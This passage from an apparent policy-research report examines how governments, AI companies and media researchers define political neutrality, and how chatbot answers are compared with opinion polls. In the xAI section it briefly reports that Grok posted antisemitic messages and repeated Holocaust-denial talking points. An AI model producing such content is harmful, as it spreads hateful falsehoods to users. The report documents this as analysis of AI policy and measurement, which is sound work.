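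The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. An agency that buys a language model must now ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for them to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks or test scores. If the agency wants more assurance, it can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests. The guidance's only example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, so a vendor that follows it would use a two-sided measure to demonstrate neutrality. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the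 order, must then pay for removing the model.

Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that vendors are evaluating themselves. Agencies only have to revise existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and the government had already signed contracts with most of the large AI companies.

In late 2026 the order and the guidance were still in force, but departments were applying them differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, spent much of the year drafting a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Jenner & Block, found that the March version mentioned DEI and called for "commercial efforts" to comply, while the June version dropped DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance.

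The final clause, effective 19 October, is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that it drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. The contractor's stated duty is therefore mainly about accuracy, but the government can still run its own tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and can suspend the model at any time. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

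The Pentagon kept more of the original language. In a memo of 20 October, it described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplied template contract terms that each part of the department can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

### What the companies promise

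OpenAI's rules come closest to Wikipedia's. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". The detailed rules are in the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition instructed the model to describe significant views fairly, especially those with reliable sources behind them, and to convey how much support each has without implying false equivalence. It also instructed the model to make the best case for a view from any part of the spectrum when a user asked for one.

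OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the new edition is reorganized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity remains the default. A Taiwanese news article, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), reports that a user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one because it has guessed the user's preferences. That rules out what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality, in which a model mirrors each user's leaning. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two editions line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

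When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading language models had historically leaned left and blamed the training data available on the internet. Its goal was for Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Source D would meet that goal on income tax.

Anthropic tests for two-sided balance, but the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 is broader. Under it, Claude should strike people across the political spectrum as fair, give balanced information, avoid loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Claude should also be able to make the case for a position in terms its supporters would recognize, which resembles the check Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed for their discourses. Claude's restraint applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence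 is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people dislike the answer.

Google's overview of its Gemini app has the plainest statement of a standard for covering the range of viewpoints. It says Gemini should reflect a wide range of views when a question can't be answered from primary sources or well-established expert consensus, unless the user has asked for one point of view.

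xAI puts accuracy first and describes Grok as truth-seeking. In 2025 it began publishing Grok's system prompts, and one version from that July told Grok to consult sources representing all parties on controversial questions and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. It also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. A broadcasting regulator would normally consult the public before changing its code, whereas a company can change a system prompt in an afternoon.

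### Whose support, and which views

| Rule | Nearest standard | What determines a view's share | Who decides which views count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Doctrine | Range | The station's judgement | The station, then the FCC |
| Due impartiality | Range, with weights | "Due weight"; at elections, party support | The broadcaster, then Ofcom |
| Wikipedia | Range and proportion | Prominence in reliable sources | Volunteer editors |
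| US executive order | Accuracy and non-partisanship | Not stated | The agency buying the model |
| OpenAI (2025 edition) | Range and proportion | Relative support, group not stated | OpenAI |
| Meta | Two-sided balance | Equal treatment of both sides | Meta |
| Anthropic | Two-sided balance and range | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Google | Range | Not stated | Google |
| xAI | Accuracy, with sources from all parties | Not stated | xAI |

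Ofcom, Wikipedia and OpenAI all use the word "significant" without setting a numerical threshold. The view of the 10 percent of people who want a sharp tax cut might or might not qualify. British broadcasters can learn how Ofcom applies the word from its published rulings on complaints, which build up a body of precedent. A user who thinks ChatGPT has left out a significant view can send feedback, but no independent body will rule on it.

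The reference population is just as vague. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI asked the model to convey how much support a view has, which could mean support among Americans, among experts or among people in the user's own country. A view on gun ownership that is common in Texas has few supporters in Japan. Google's and Anthropic's rules avoid this problem because they don't mention proportions, but applying them requires deciding where expert consensus ends or who counts as reasonable and informed.

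The American rules have become vaguer. The order gave one example of an ideological dogma, but the budget office removed it without supplying another, so vendors have less guidance on what the government objects to.

### The state as censor and as customer

Critics object that a government which defines neutrality can itself narrow debate, and the order's vagueness is central to that objection. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes the order as a largely undefined ideological filter. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in an article carried by Jewish World Review, suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", which he considered a point of view in itself. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) suggests that companies could comply by blocking questions on sensitive subjects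 or telling a model to treat presidential orders as authoritative. Because companies build public products on the same models, a student asking ChatGPT about climate change could get much the same answer as an Environmental Protection Agency official. The Brennan Center acknowledges that companies might change only their marketing.

The main reply is that the government is acting as a customer. It cannot ban certain types of speech by law, but it may send a message through its spending, as Hughes (2025) explains in *Vast procurement powers of US on display*. An agency that uses a model to summarize benefit claims has good reason to want the model to be accurate and non-partisan, and it asks the same of its staff. In an analysis that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted in *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the order was probably constitutional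 and its principles were reasonable, though imperfectly worded.

Jain accepts part of this reply, as long as the restrictions relate to how the government uses the product. Courts have also deferred to the government's choice of contractors because they assume it is making a genuine managerial decision. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that they should not defer when the government retaliates against a speaker. The reply is therefore stronger for the accuracy requirement, which any buyer might impose, than for an order that names only one side's ideas as dogma.

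Even-handed enforcement would make the order stronger. Hickok reports that a coalition that includes her organization complained to the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial talking points. As of March 2026, the government was still expanding its use of Grok. Hickok takes this as a sign that officials tolerate some biases, but they may simply be lax, since she found no sign that they had penalized any other vendor either.

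## What studies of news media found

Few of these rules include a way to measure whether a source complies. Researchers who study newspapers and television have worked on that problem for decades. Some score an outlet on a left-right scale and compare it with politicians, voters or readers, while others count the speakers or viewpoints included in a story.

### Distance from the political centre

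Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, scored 20 American news outlets by the think tanks and campaign groups they cited. They used the scale of Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group that rates members of Congress by their votes, from about 0 (most conservative) to about 100 (most liberal). They counted how often members of Congress cited each group in speeches, then how often each outlet cited it in news stories, excluding editorials. A newspaper that cites one think tank twice as often as another gets the score of a legislator who would cite them in the same ratio.

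With many think tanks, this takes a formula. The probability that a legislator with ADA score *x* cites think tank *j*, rather than another one, is

P(j) = exp(aⱼ + bⱼx) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖx)

Here *a* is a think tank's general appeal, for example from a reputation for good research, and *b* is how much its appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal. The sum runs over all the think tanks, so the probabilities add up to 1. The same formula applies to news outlets, except that their *x* is unknown. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the citations, so nobody has to decide whether a think tank is left-wing.

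Groseclose and Milyo put the centrist American voter at 50.1, and 18 of the 20 outlets were to the left of that. The *New York Times* and *CBS Evening News* both scored 73.7, close to the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman. Only Fox News' *Special Report* (39.7) and the *Washington Times* (35.4) were to the right. The strangest result was for the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, which scored 85.1 based on four months of stories, slightly to the left of the average Democrat in Congress.

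The figure of 50.1 is an average of the House and the Senate, and hardly anyone in Congress was near it. The average Republican scored 16.1 and the average Democrat 84.3, and in 1999 only three of the 100 senators scored between 33 and 67. Congress was much like the country in the tax example, where half the people want a sharp cut and half want a sharp rise. Outlets with opposite slants can also cancel out in an average. Groseclose and Milyo calculate that someone who watched *Special Report* and the ABC and NBC evening news every night would get almost perfectly balanced news, 0.4 points left of centre. That viewer might still never hear a position that all three programmes ignored.

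The method works only if reporters and politicians choose whom to cite in the same way. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives several reasons to doubt that they do. Reporters may look for technical expertise where politicians look for agreement, so if more of the recognized experts work at liberal think tanks, the press will seem liberal. A story about racism may quote the civil rights group NAACP without quoting an opponent, and few readers would want one. The conservative Heritage Foundation devotes much of its effort to lobbying Congress, and the method counts any success as liberal bias in the press. Groseclose and Milyo tried to allow for expertise by checking whether a group's staff had titles such as "fellow" or "economist", and their results barely changed. Nyhan replies that some conservative think tanks had copied the titles without the scholarship.

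The more basic question, which polling comparisons of AI models would later face too, is why distance from the centre should count as bias. Groseclose and Milyo wrote that their definition had nothing to do with accuracy and invited readers to substitute the word "slant". They also thought that journalists rarely lie but constantly leave out facts that one side would mention, which sounds more like a complaint about the range of coverage. They considered a rival definition, under which an unbiased reporter gives all the relevant facts or a representative sample of them, and said that journalists should perhaps pursue that ideal first. They didn't use it because nobody could list all the relevant facts.

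Under the centrist standard, unbiased coverage can go against most of the facts, as their own example shows. Suppose most of the facts favour free trade, but liberals and moderates in Congress believe it is harmful and mostly cite facts against it. An unbiased journalist must then also give more facts against it. "The center has no monopoly on truth," Nyhan objects. The center also moves, so a newspaper could become biased after an election even if its coverage stayed the same.

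### Newspapers and their readers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, looked at politicians' language instead of their sources, which Nyhan considers a better starting point. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. After setting aside procedural and very common phrases, Gentzkow and Shapiro used a computer to pick out the 1,000 phrases whose use differed most reliably between the parties and count them in 433 daily newspapers, which had 74 percent of the country's daily circulation.

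For each phrase *p*, the researchers fitted a straight line, f = aₚ + bₚy, where *f* is the phrase's share of a politician's partisan phrases and *y* is George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that politician's constituency. They then estimated the *y* that best fits a newspaper's own phrase shares:

y = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) / Σ bₚ²

The result is an estimate of how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. It allows comparisons between newspapers, but Gentzkow and Shapiro say they are not comparing newspapers with "unbiased" reporting.

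The measure is noisy. When the researchers applied it to politicians, whose *y* they already knew, only 37 percent of the variation in the scores reflected real differences. Coverage of a topic can also register as slant. They had to exclude the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, because it used "African American" so often that its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average.

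A newspaper's slant was more closely related to its readers' politics than to who owned it. Among newspapers in the same state, the politics of the local market explained 22 percent of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained only 4 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Readers might have got their politics from the newspaper, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the analysis using only the variation in local politics that church attendance predicts, since a newspaper is unlikely to change how often people go to church. They got a similar result. They also estimated that the average newspaper had roughly the slant that would earn it the most money. Owners may still influence coverage of particular subjects. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study that found newspapers covered the Telecommunications Act of 1996 more favourably when their parent companies stood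 to gain from it.

If newspapers follow their readers' views, the press as a whole can match public opinion while each reader sees little of its range. Suppose most people in one city want higher income tax, most people in another want lower, and each city has one newspaper, which leans the same way as its readers. Together, the two papers may match public opinion quite well. But a reader in either city mostly finds the view her neighbours hold, and if she disagrees with them, she finds little of her own. Source B in the tax example has a similar weakness, but it assigns positions at random, so its readers have some chance of seeing a view they didn't expect.

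The Economist's *A Biased Market* similarly concludes from this research that competition gives different points of view an outlet, but that people who want an unbiased picture must find the time to read many newspapers.

### Views that never reach the news

A left-right score cannot detect a view that every outlet omits. In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book about the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided political ideas into three spheres. The sphere of consensus holds values that journalists assume everyone shares, so they see no need to present an opposing view. The sphere of legitimate controversy covers the disputes of elections and legislatures, which journalists try to report with balance. The sphere of deviance holds ideas outside respectable politics, which journalists ignore or condemn. The FCC, for instance, put communists there. A reporter can therefore treat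 every side of a legitimate controversy fairly and still omit views from outside that sphere. Karppinen describes a similar criticism of mainstream journalism, that it offers plurality only "within the box".

Hallin's *The Uncensored War* examined Vietnam War coverage in the *New York Times* from 1961 to 1965 and in a sample of network evening news from August 1965 to the ceasefire of January 1973, according to a *Los Angeles Times* review. Hallin found that the American media, often blamed for losing the war, were mostly docile. Coverage grew more critical as politicians divided over the war. Their division moved the war from the sphere of consensus into the sphere of legitimate controversy. Pach, in *The US News Media and Vietnam*, agrees that reports often stressed American military effectiveness, but adds that many, even some about victories, showed a difficult war in which success didn't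 last.

*Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, published by the political scientist W. Lance Bennett in 1990, turned this kind of observation into a testable hypothesis. Bennett proposed that journalists "index" the news, meaning that they adjust the range of views in it to the range among powerful officials. He tested this on coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. For about three years a majority in the House of Representatives resisted President Reagan's requests for military aid, and polls showed that most of the public opposed it too. In 1986 the House gave in, after a campaign that accused opponents of being soft on communism. Public opposition remained, so a drop in critical coverage would suggest that journalists were following officials rather than the public.

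Two coders read the summaries of 2,148 *New York Times* articles and editorials and recorded every opinion about the policy. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from American officials and only 139 from anyone else in the country, including opinion polls. After resistance in the House collapsed, opposing opinions from outside government nearly disappeared from the paper, and a few editorials encouraged a policy the paper had previously opposed.

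The study covered one newspaper and one issue, and coverage may also have dropped because newspapers lose interest in a dispute once a vote has settled it. But the small share of outside voices does not depend on what happened after the vote. Indexing also produces both faults at once, since leaving out opponents of the policy moved the coverage away from majority opinion. Bennett thought it reasonable for journalists to favour officials unless those officials were ignoring a stable majority of the public or behaving improperly, in which case he thought journalists should bring in other voices.

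In its wagon wheel report of 2007, the BBC had set itself a broader aim than balancing two sides. Researchers at Cardiff University compared its news coverage of immigration, religion and the European Union in 2007 and 2012, for a review of breadth of opinion that the BBC Trust published in 2013. Party politicians made up 49 percent of the sources in 2007 and 55 percent in 2012. On the EU, their share rose from 65 to 79 percent. The researchers concluded that the BBC still practised impartiality mainly by setting Labour against the Conservatives.

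Stuart Prebble, a former television executive who led the review, was more positive about the BBC's range overall. But he also found that it had been slow to reflect the public's concern about immigration and the growing support for leaving the EU. The review therefore raised problems of both range and representativeness. More airtime for people who wanted to leave the EU would have helped with both, at least until they too became one side of a two-sided debate that left out other views.

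Counting politicians measures viewpoints only indirectly, since two politicians may agree and one academic may explain three positions. Masini and Van Aelst (2017), in *Actor diversity and viewpoint diversity*, counted both types of speaker and viewpoints in 642 articles about immigration from six Flemish newspapers. They sorted speakers into 11 types, such as politicians, civil servants and immigrants, and viewpoints into three: immigration or immigrants as a threat, immigrants as victims, and immigration or immigrants as a benefit. The average article had fewer than two types of speaker and less than one viewpoint, since some articles had no viewpoint. The newspapers usually ran about one article on immigration a day, and when they ran more, the extra articles seldom added a viewpoint.

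Each additional type of speaker in an article was associated with about 14 percent more viewpoints. Because articles averaged less than one viewpoint, that is only about an eighth of a viewpoint, so adding speakers is an inefficient way to add range. Longer articles also contained more viewpoints. One article that included all three viewpoints ran to 2,810 words, compared with an average of 650. The choice of speaker also affected an article's direction. The researchers estimated that an article had a 67 percent chance of being favourable to immigration if it quoted or paraphrased an individual immigrant, and 31 percent if it did not. "Favourable" here includes portraying immigrants as victims.

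Three categories are a coarse measure of range. An article describing immigration as a threat to wages and one describing it as a threat to national culture would count as expressing the same viewpoint, although a trade unionist might accept the first and reject the second.

### Equal space on climate change

Climate change is the best-documented case of false balance. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35 percent presented both views but emphasized the human contribution. Scientists had by then largely agreed that humans were contributing, so giving the two views equal attention misrepresented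 the science.

The Boykoffs studied articles rather than readers, but later experiments suggest that such coverage misleads people. In work published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts took each side of various economic questions. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling the questions on which experts agreed from those on which they were divided. Because these participants had the correct numbers, the result suggests that a source may not be able to avoid false balance by stating how much support each view has.

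The pattern in climate coverage did not last. In 2021, Lucy McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues reported that about 90 percent of 4,856 articles from five English-speaking countries between 2005 and 2019 represented the science accurately, though several conservative newspapers did worse. Editors had stopped treating the human contribution to global warming as a matter of legitimate controversy, which made coverage more accurate by narrowing the range of views. Matching public opinion would not have achieved this, since doubts about the human role were much more common among the American public than among climate scientists.

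### From newspapers to chatbots

Most of these measurement problems also apply to AI. An audit that scores a chatbot's vocabulary can mistake a topic for a slant, as happened with the *Chicago Defender*. An audit that compares the chatbot with the political centre has to redefine that centre after every election. A chatbot that relies on news coverage probably also reproduces some of its indexing. If officials never debated a view and reporters therefore never quoted it, the model has less text about that view to learn from or find in a search.

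American newspapers varied in slant partly because each one served a particular place, whereas the same chatbot serves every city. Its maker could choose a single slant that suits the average customer, which would remove the variety between cities. It could also let the chatbot adapt to each user, matching one person's views as a local newspaper matched those of its readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that slant follows demand gives some reason to expect chatbots that adapt, though a company that fears a political scandal has reasons to prefer a single slant.

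A reader in Flanders who suspected that her newspaper was leaving something out could buy another of the six. A chatbot user often gets one answer from one of a few companies, and switching to another company's chatbot helps only if its model gives different arguments. But most American cities had only one daily newspaper, and most people do not read six, so this contrast is easy to exaggerate. Unlike a newspaper reader, a chatbot user who suspects there is another side can also ask for it and get an answer in seconds.

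## Comparisons of AI answers with opinion polls

The most direct test of whether a chatbot's answers represent public opinion is to ask it the questions that pollsters ask the public and compare the answers. Media researchers could not question a newspaper this way, so they had to infer its politics from the phrases it used or the people it quoted.

### From a question to a score

The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice survey question with a letter for each option. Before a language model writes each piece of text, it calculates a probability for every piece that could come next. The researcher takes the probabilities of the answer letters and rescales them to add up to 100 percent.

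Suppose a model, asked about the top rate of tax, gives the five letters probabilities of 2, 8, 30, 16 and 4 percent. These add up to 60 percent, and the other 40 percent belongs to replies that begin differently, such as with "As an AI". The researcher divides each probability by 0.6 to get 3, 13, 50, 27 and 7 percent, and treats these as the model's distribution of opinion. If a company does not reveal the probabilities, the researcher can ask the question many times and count the answers.

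The researcher then compares these figures with the share of the public that chose each option. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of opinion, measured as amount times distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the simple mismatch in shares, it accounts for how far apart two answers are.

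The score for a set of questions *Q* is

score = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − W(model, public) / (N − 1)]

where *W* is the distance on one question and *N* is the number of options. Opinion can move at most *N* − 1 steps, so dividing by that number keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In the tax example, Source A puts everything on position 3. To match the public, 20 percent has to move one step to position 2, 20 percent one step to position 4, 10 percent two steps to position 1, and 10 percent two steps to position 5. These moves add up to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. Dividing by 4 gives 0.2, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.80.

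| Source | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: always position 3 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B: one at random, by support | 0 | 1.00 |
| C: all five equally | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| D: only 1 and 5, equally | 1.2 | 0.70 |

Source A scores 0.80 although it never mentions four of the five positions. That score is weaker than it looks, because the lowest possible score here is 0.50, which a source would get by always giving position 1 or always giving position 5. A program that picked answer letters at random would score 0.90, the same as Source C.

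The score also does not show which way a source leans. A source that always favoured a small cut and one that always favoured a small rise would both get 0.70. To find a lean, researchers have to check which groups of people a model matches best.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 surveys by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused much of the study's design.

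Each of the 60 groups matched the public better than any of the nine models did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious, but AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models. No model matched people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers well.

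These are the scores of one base model and one post-trained model from OpenAI:

| Group | ada (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model, text-davinci-003, matched liberals better than it matched conservatives, which is the left-wing lean that the study reported. But ada matched liberals even better, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. For example, it put more than 99 percent on approving of Joe Biden, which exceeds his approval rate even among Democrats. The options it favored were the most common answers among liberals and moderates, so an auditor who looked only at each group's most common answer would have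 judged it highly representative of Democrats.

The base models' good scores may also be misleading. If a weak model has learned nothing about a question and so spreads its probability evenly, it benefits in the same way as Source C. A high score therefore does not prove that a model has learned what people think.

The lean also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues then prompted the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of each of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to each group's, but the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups remained.

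### Opinion in other countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method beyond the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and tested one of Anthropic's models on it.

Their score was one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions lie from the midpoint between them. If *P* is the model's distribution, *H* is a country's, and *M* is the average of the two, the distance is

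√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ H log₂(H/M))

This measure ignores the order of the options and heavily penalizes a source that gives no probability to answers people give. On the tax question, Source A drops from 0.80 on OpinionQA's measure to about 0.37 on this one, while Source C drops only from 0.90 to 0.78. Scores from the two studies therefore cannot be compared with each other.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. As with text-davinci-003, they were too uniform. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

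The model's answers became more like those of Russians, on average, when it was told to answer as a Russian, but not when it was asked in Russian. The change came partly from stereotyping. About 31 percent of Russians thought sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, almost the same as the share of Americans. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when answering as a Russian. It then gave "morally acceptable", which 42 percent of Russians chose, a probability of 0.5 percent, so a minority view appeared to be the view of nearly everyone who took a side.

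### The effect of post-training

Sorensen and colleagues tested more directly whether post-training caused the poor match. They ran GlobalOpinionQA on several models before and after post-training and compared the answers with opinion in the United States, Japan and Germany. In every case, post-training increased the distance. The distance from American opinion rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, a small Google model, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, but the researchers were not sure that they had a true before-and-after pair. American and Japanese opinion are 0.26 apart, so even before post-training the models were further from American opinion than Japanese opinion is.

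Post-training could increase the distance between a model's answers and the public's by shifting the answers toward one side, which is a political slant, or by concentrating them on fewer options without favouring either side. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training concentrated the answers, and called for more research on how much of the increase in distance this explains. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. The early studies give good evidence that post-training narrowed the spread of answers, and weaker evidence that it moved them to the left.

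### An average American

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, answer a Pew political quiz as an "average American". They repeated the quiz 200 times because individual answers varied, and found that the averages stabilized after about 100 rounds.

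Motoki and colleagues checked how closely GPT-4's answers for an average American followed those of left-wing Americans on 19 questions. They counted people as left-wing if they felt warmly about Joe Biden and coldly about Donald Trump. Where the left-wing answer was 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, GPT-4's answer tended to be about 7.5 points higher, and the real average American's about 4.5 points higher. Neither measurably followed right-wing answers. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's average American was further left than the real one.

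The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 questions. The slope is 0.752 for GPT-4 (standard error 0.164) and 0.447 for the public (standard error 0.070). If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold for significance. A slope also measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, not how far apart they are.

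GPT-4 was role-playing, so the result reflects how it portrays the public rather than how it answers by default. An inaccurate portrayal matters most when a user asks what other people think.

### Simulated people who are too alike

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of whether models can replace people in surveys. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the age, race, income, party and other traits of each of 7,530 people from the American National Election Study. They then asked it to rate groups such as Muslims, immigrants and Republicans from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as that person might.

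The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied too little from one simulated person to the next. Source A is the extreme case. Its average of 3 matches the public's exactly, but its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is zero, while the public's is about 1.1.

Bisbee and colleagues also found that the simulated data misrepresented who held which views. They estimated how characteristics such as age or education were related to the ratings, and 48 percent of the estimates from simulated data differed significantly from those based on real people. In about a third of those cases, the relationship was reversed. When the researchers repeated the prompt three months later, they got different results because OpenAI had changed the model.

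Some of the lost variety comes from asking a model to imitate one person at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of questioning GPT-4o-mini, using 84 questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. In one, the model answered 20 times as a member of a group, such as conservative white women. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. On average, the standard deviation was too low by 0.423 for the simulated answers and too high by 0.042 for the direct estimates. The direct estimates were also closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of cases. So a model can estimate fairly well how a group's opinions divide and still give nearly the same answer each time it speaks as a member. A chatbot might therefore be able to tell a user how opinion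 is split even if its own answers don't match the polls.

Newer models still estimate public opinion poorly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test of six models, each playing 640 invented people. The models' answers differed from the public's by 23 to 31 percentage points, and GPT-6-sol was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, no model got the direction of the difference right more than 51 times. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) describes a Pew experiment in which simulated respondents also estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

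Opinions in a population vary both between groups and among the people within each group. Simulations mostly lose the variation within groups, but they can exaggerate the differences between group averages. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same Pew report, found that simulated respondents tended to overstate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. This makes the simulated population stereotyped, with Democrats and Republicans further apart than in reality and too much agreement within each party.

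Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten American and Canadian surveys and found that they exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others. Using the survey's average answer for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

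Describing the simulated people in more detail does not reliably make their opinions more varied. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had seven models answer 100 open-ended questions in the roles of 20 people. Adding one sentence about each person's occupation made the opinions more varied, but adding age, race, gender and location did little more and sometimes reduced the variety. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

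These studies mostly test how well a model can imitate people on request. They matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use a model in place of a poll, but less to someone who asks a chatbot about income tax without assigning it a persona.

### When the model need not choose

The polling method depends on getting a model to pick an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how models respond when they don't have to pick one. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers.

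Without such a prompt, most of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested chose an option less than half the time, and four never did. The researchers read 100 of the answers that did not fit the format. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them, argued for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. The researchers also tried increasingly forceful prompts, including one warning that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. These prompts made some models comply and others stop answering.

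Small changes in wording also affected how far the models leaned, though the direction was fairly stable. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position on the test moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 14. Both models stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart throughout.

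*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the Political Compass Test, a fixed-choice test, cannot capture the richness of a free answer, but defends it as a consistent way to compare many models. It also cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on several political tests. But tests with the same format could share the same fault, so their agreement does not show how a model answers when it can write freely.

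To address that gap, Motoki and colleagues had GPT-4 write short essays on each theme in the quiz from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. They then used another language model to measure whether the general essay was more similar to the left-wing or the right-wing one. It was closer to the left-wing essay on 13 of 19 themes and to the right-wing essay on four, including American military supremacy, with two ties. The lean found in the questionnaire also appeared in written text, but a single score would hide the exceptions.

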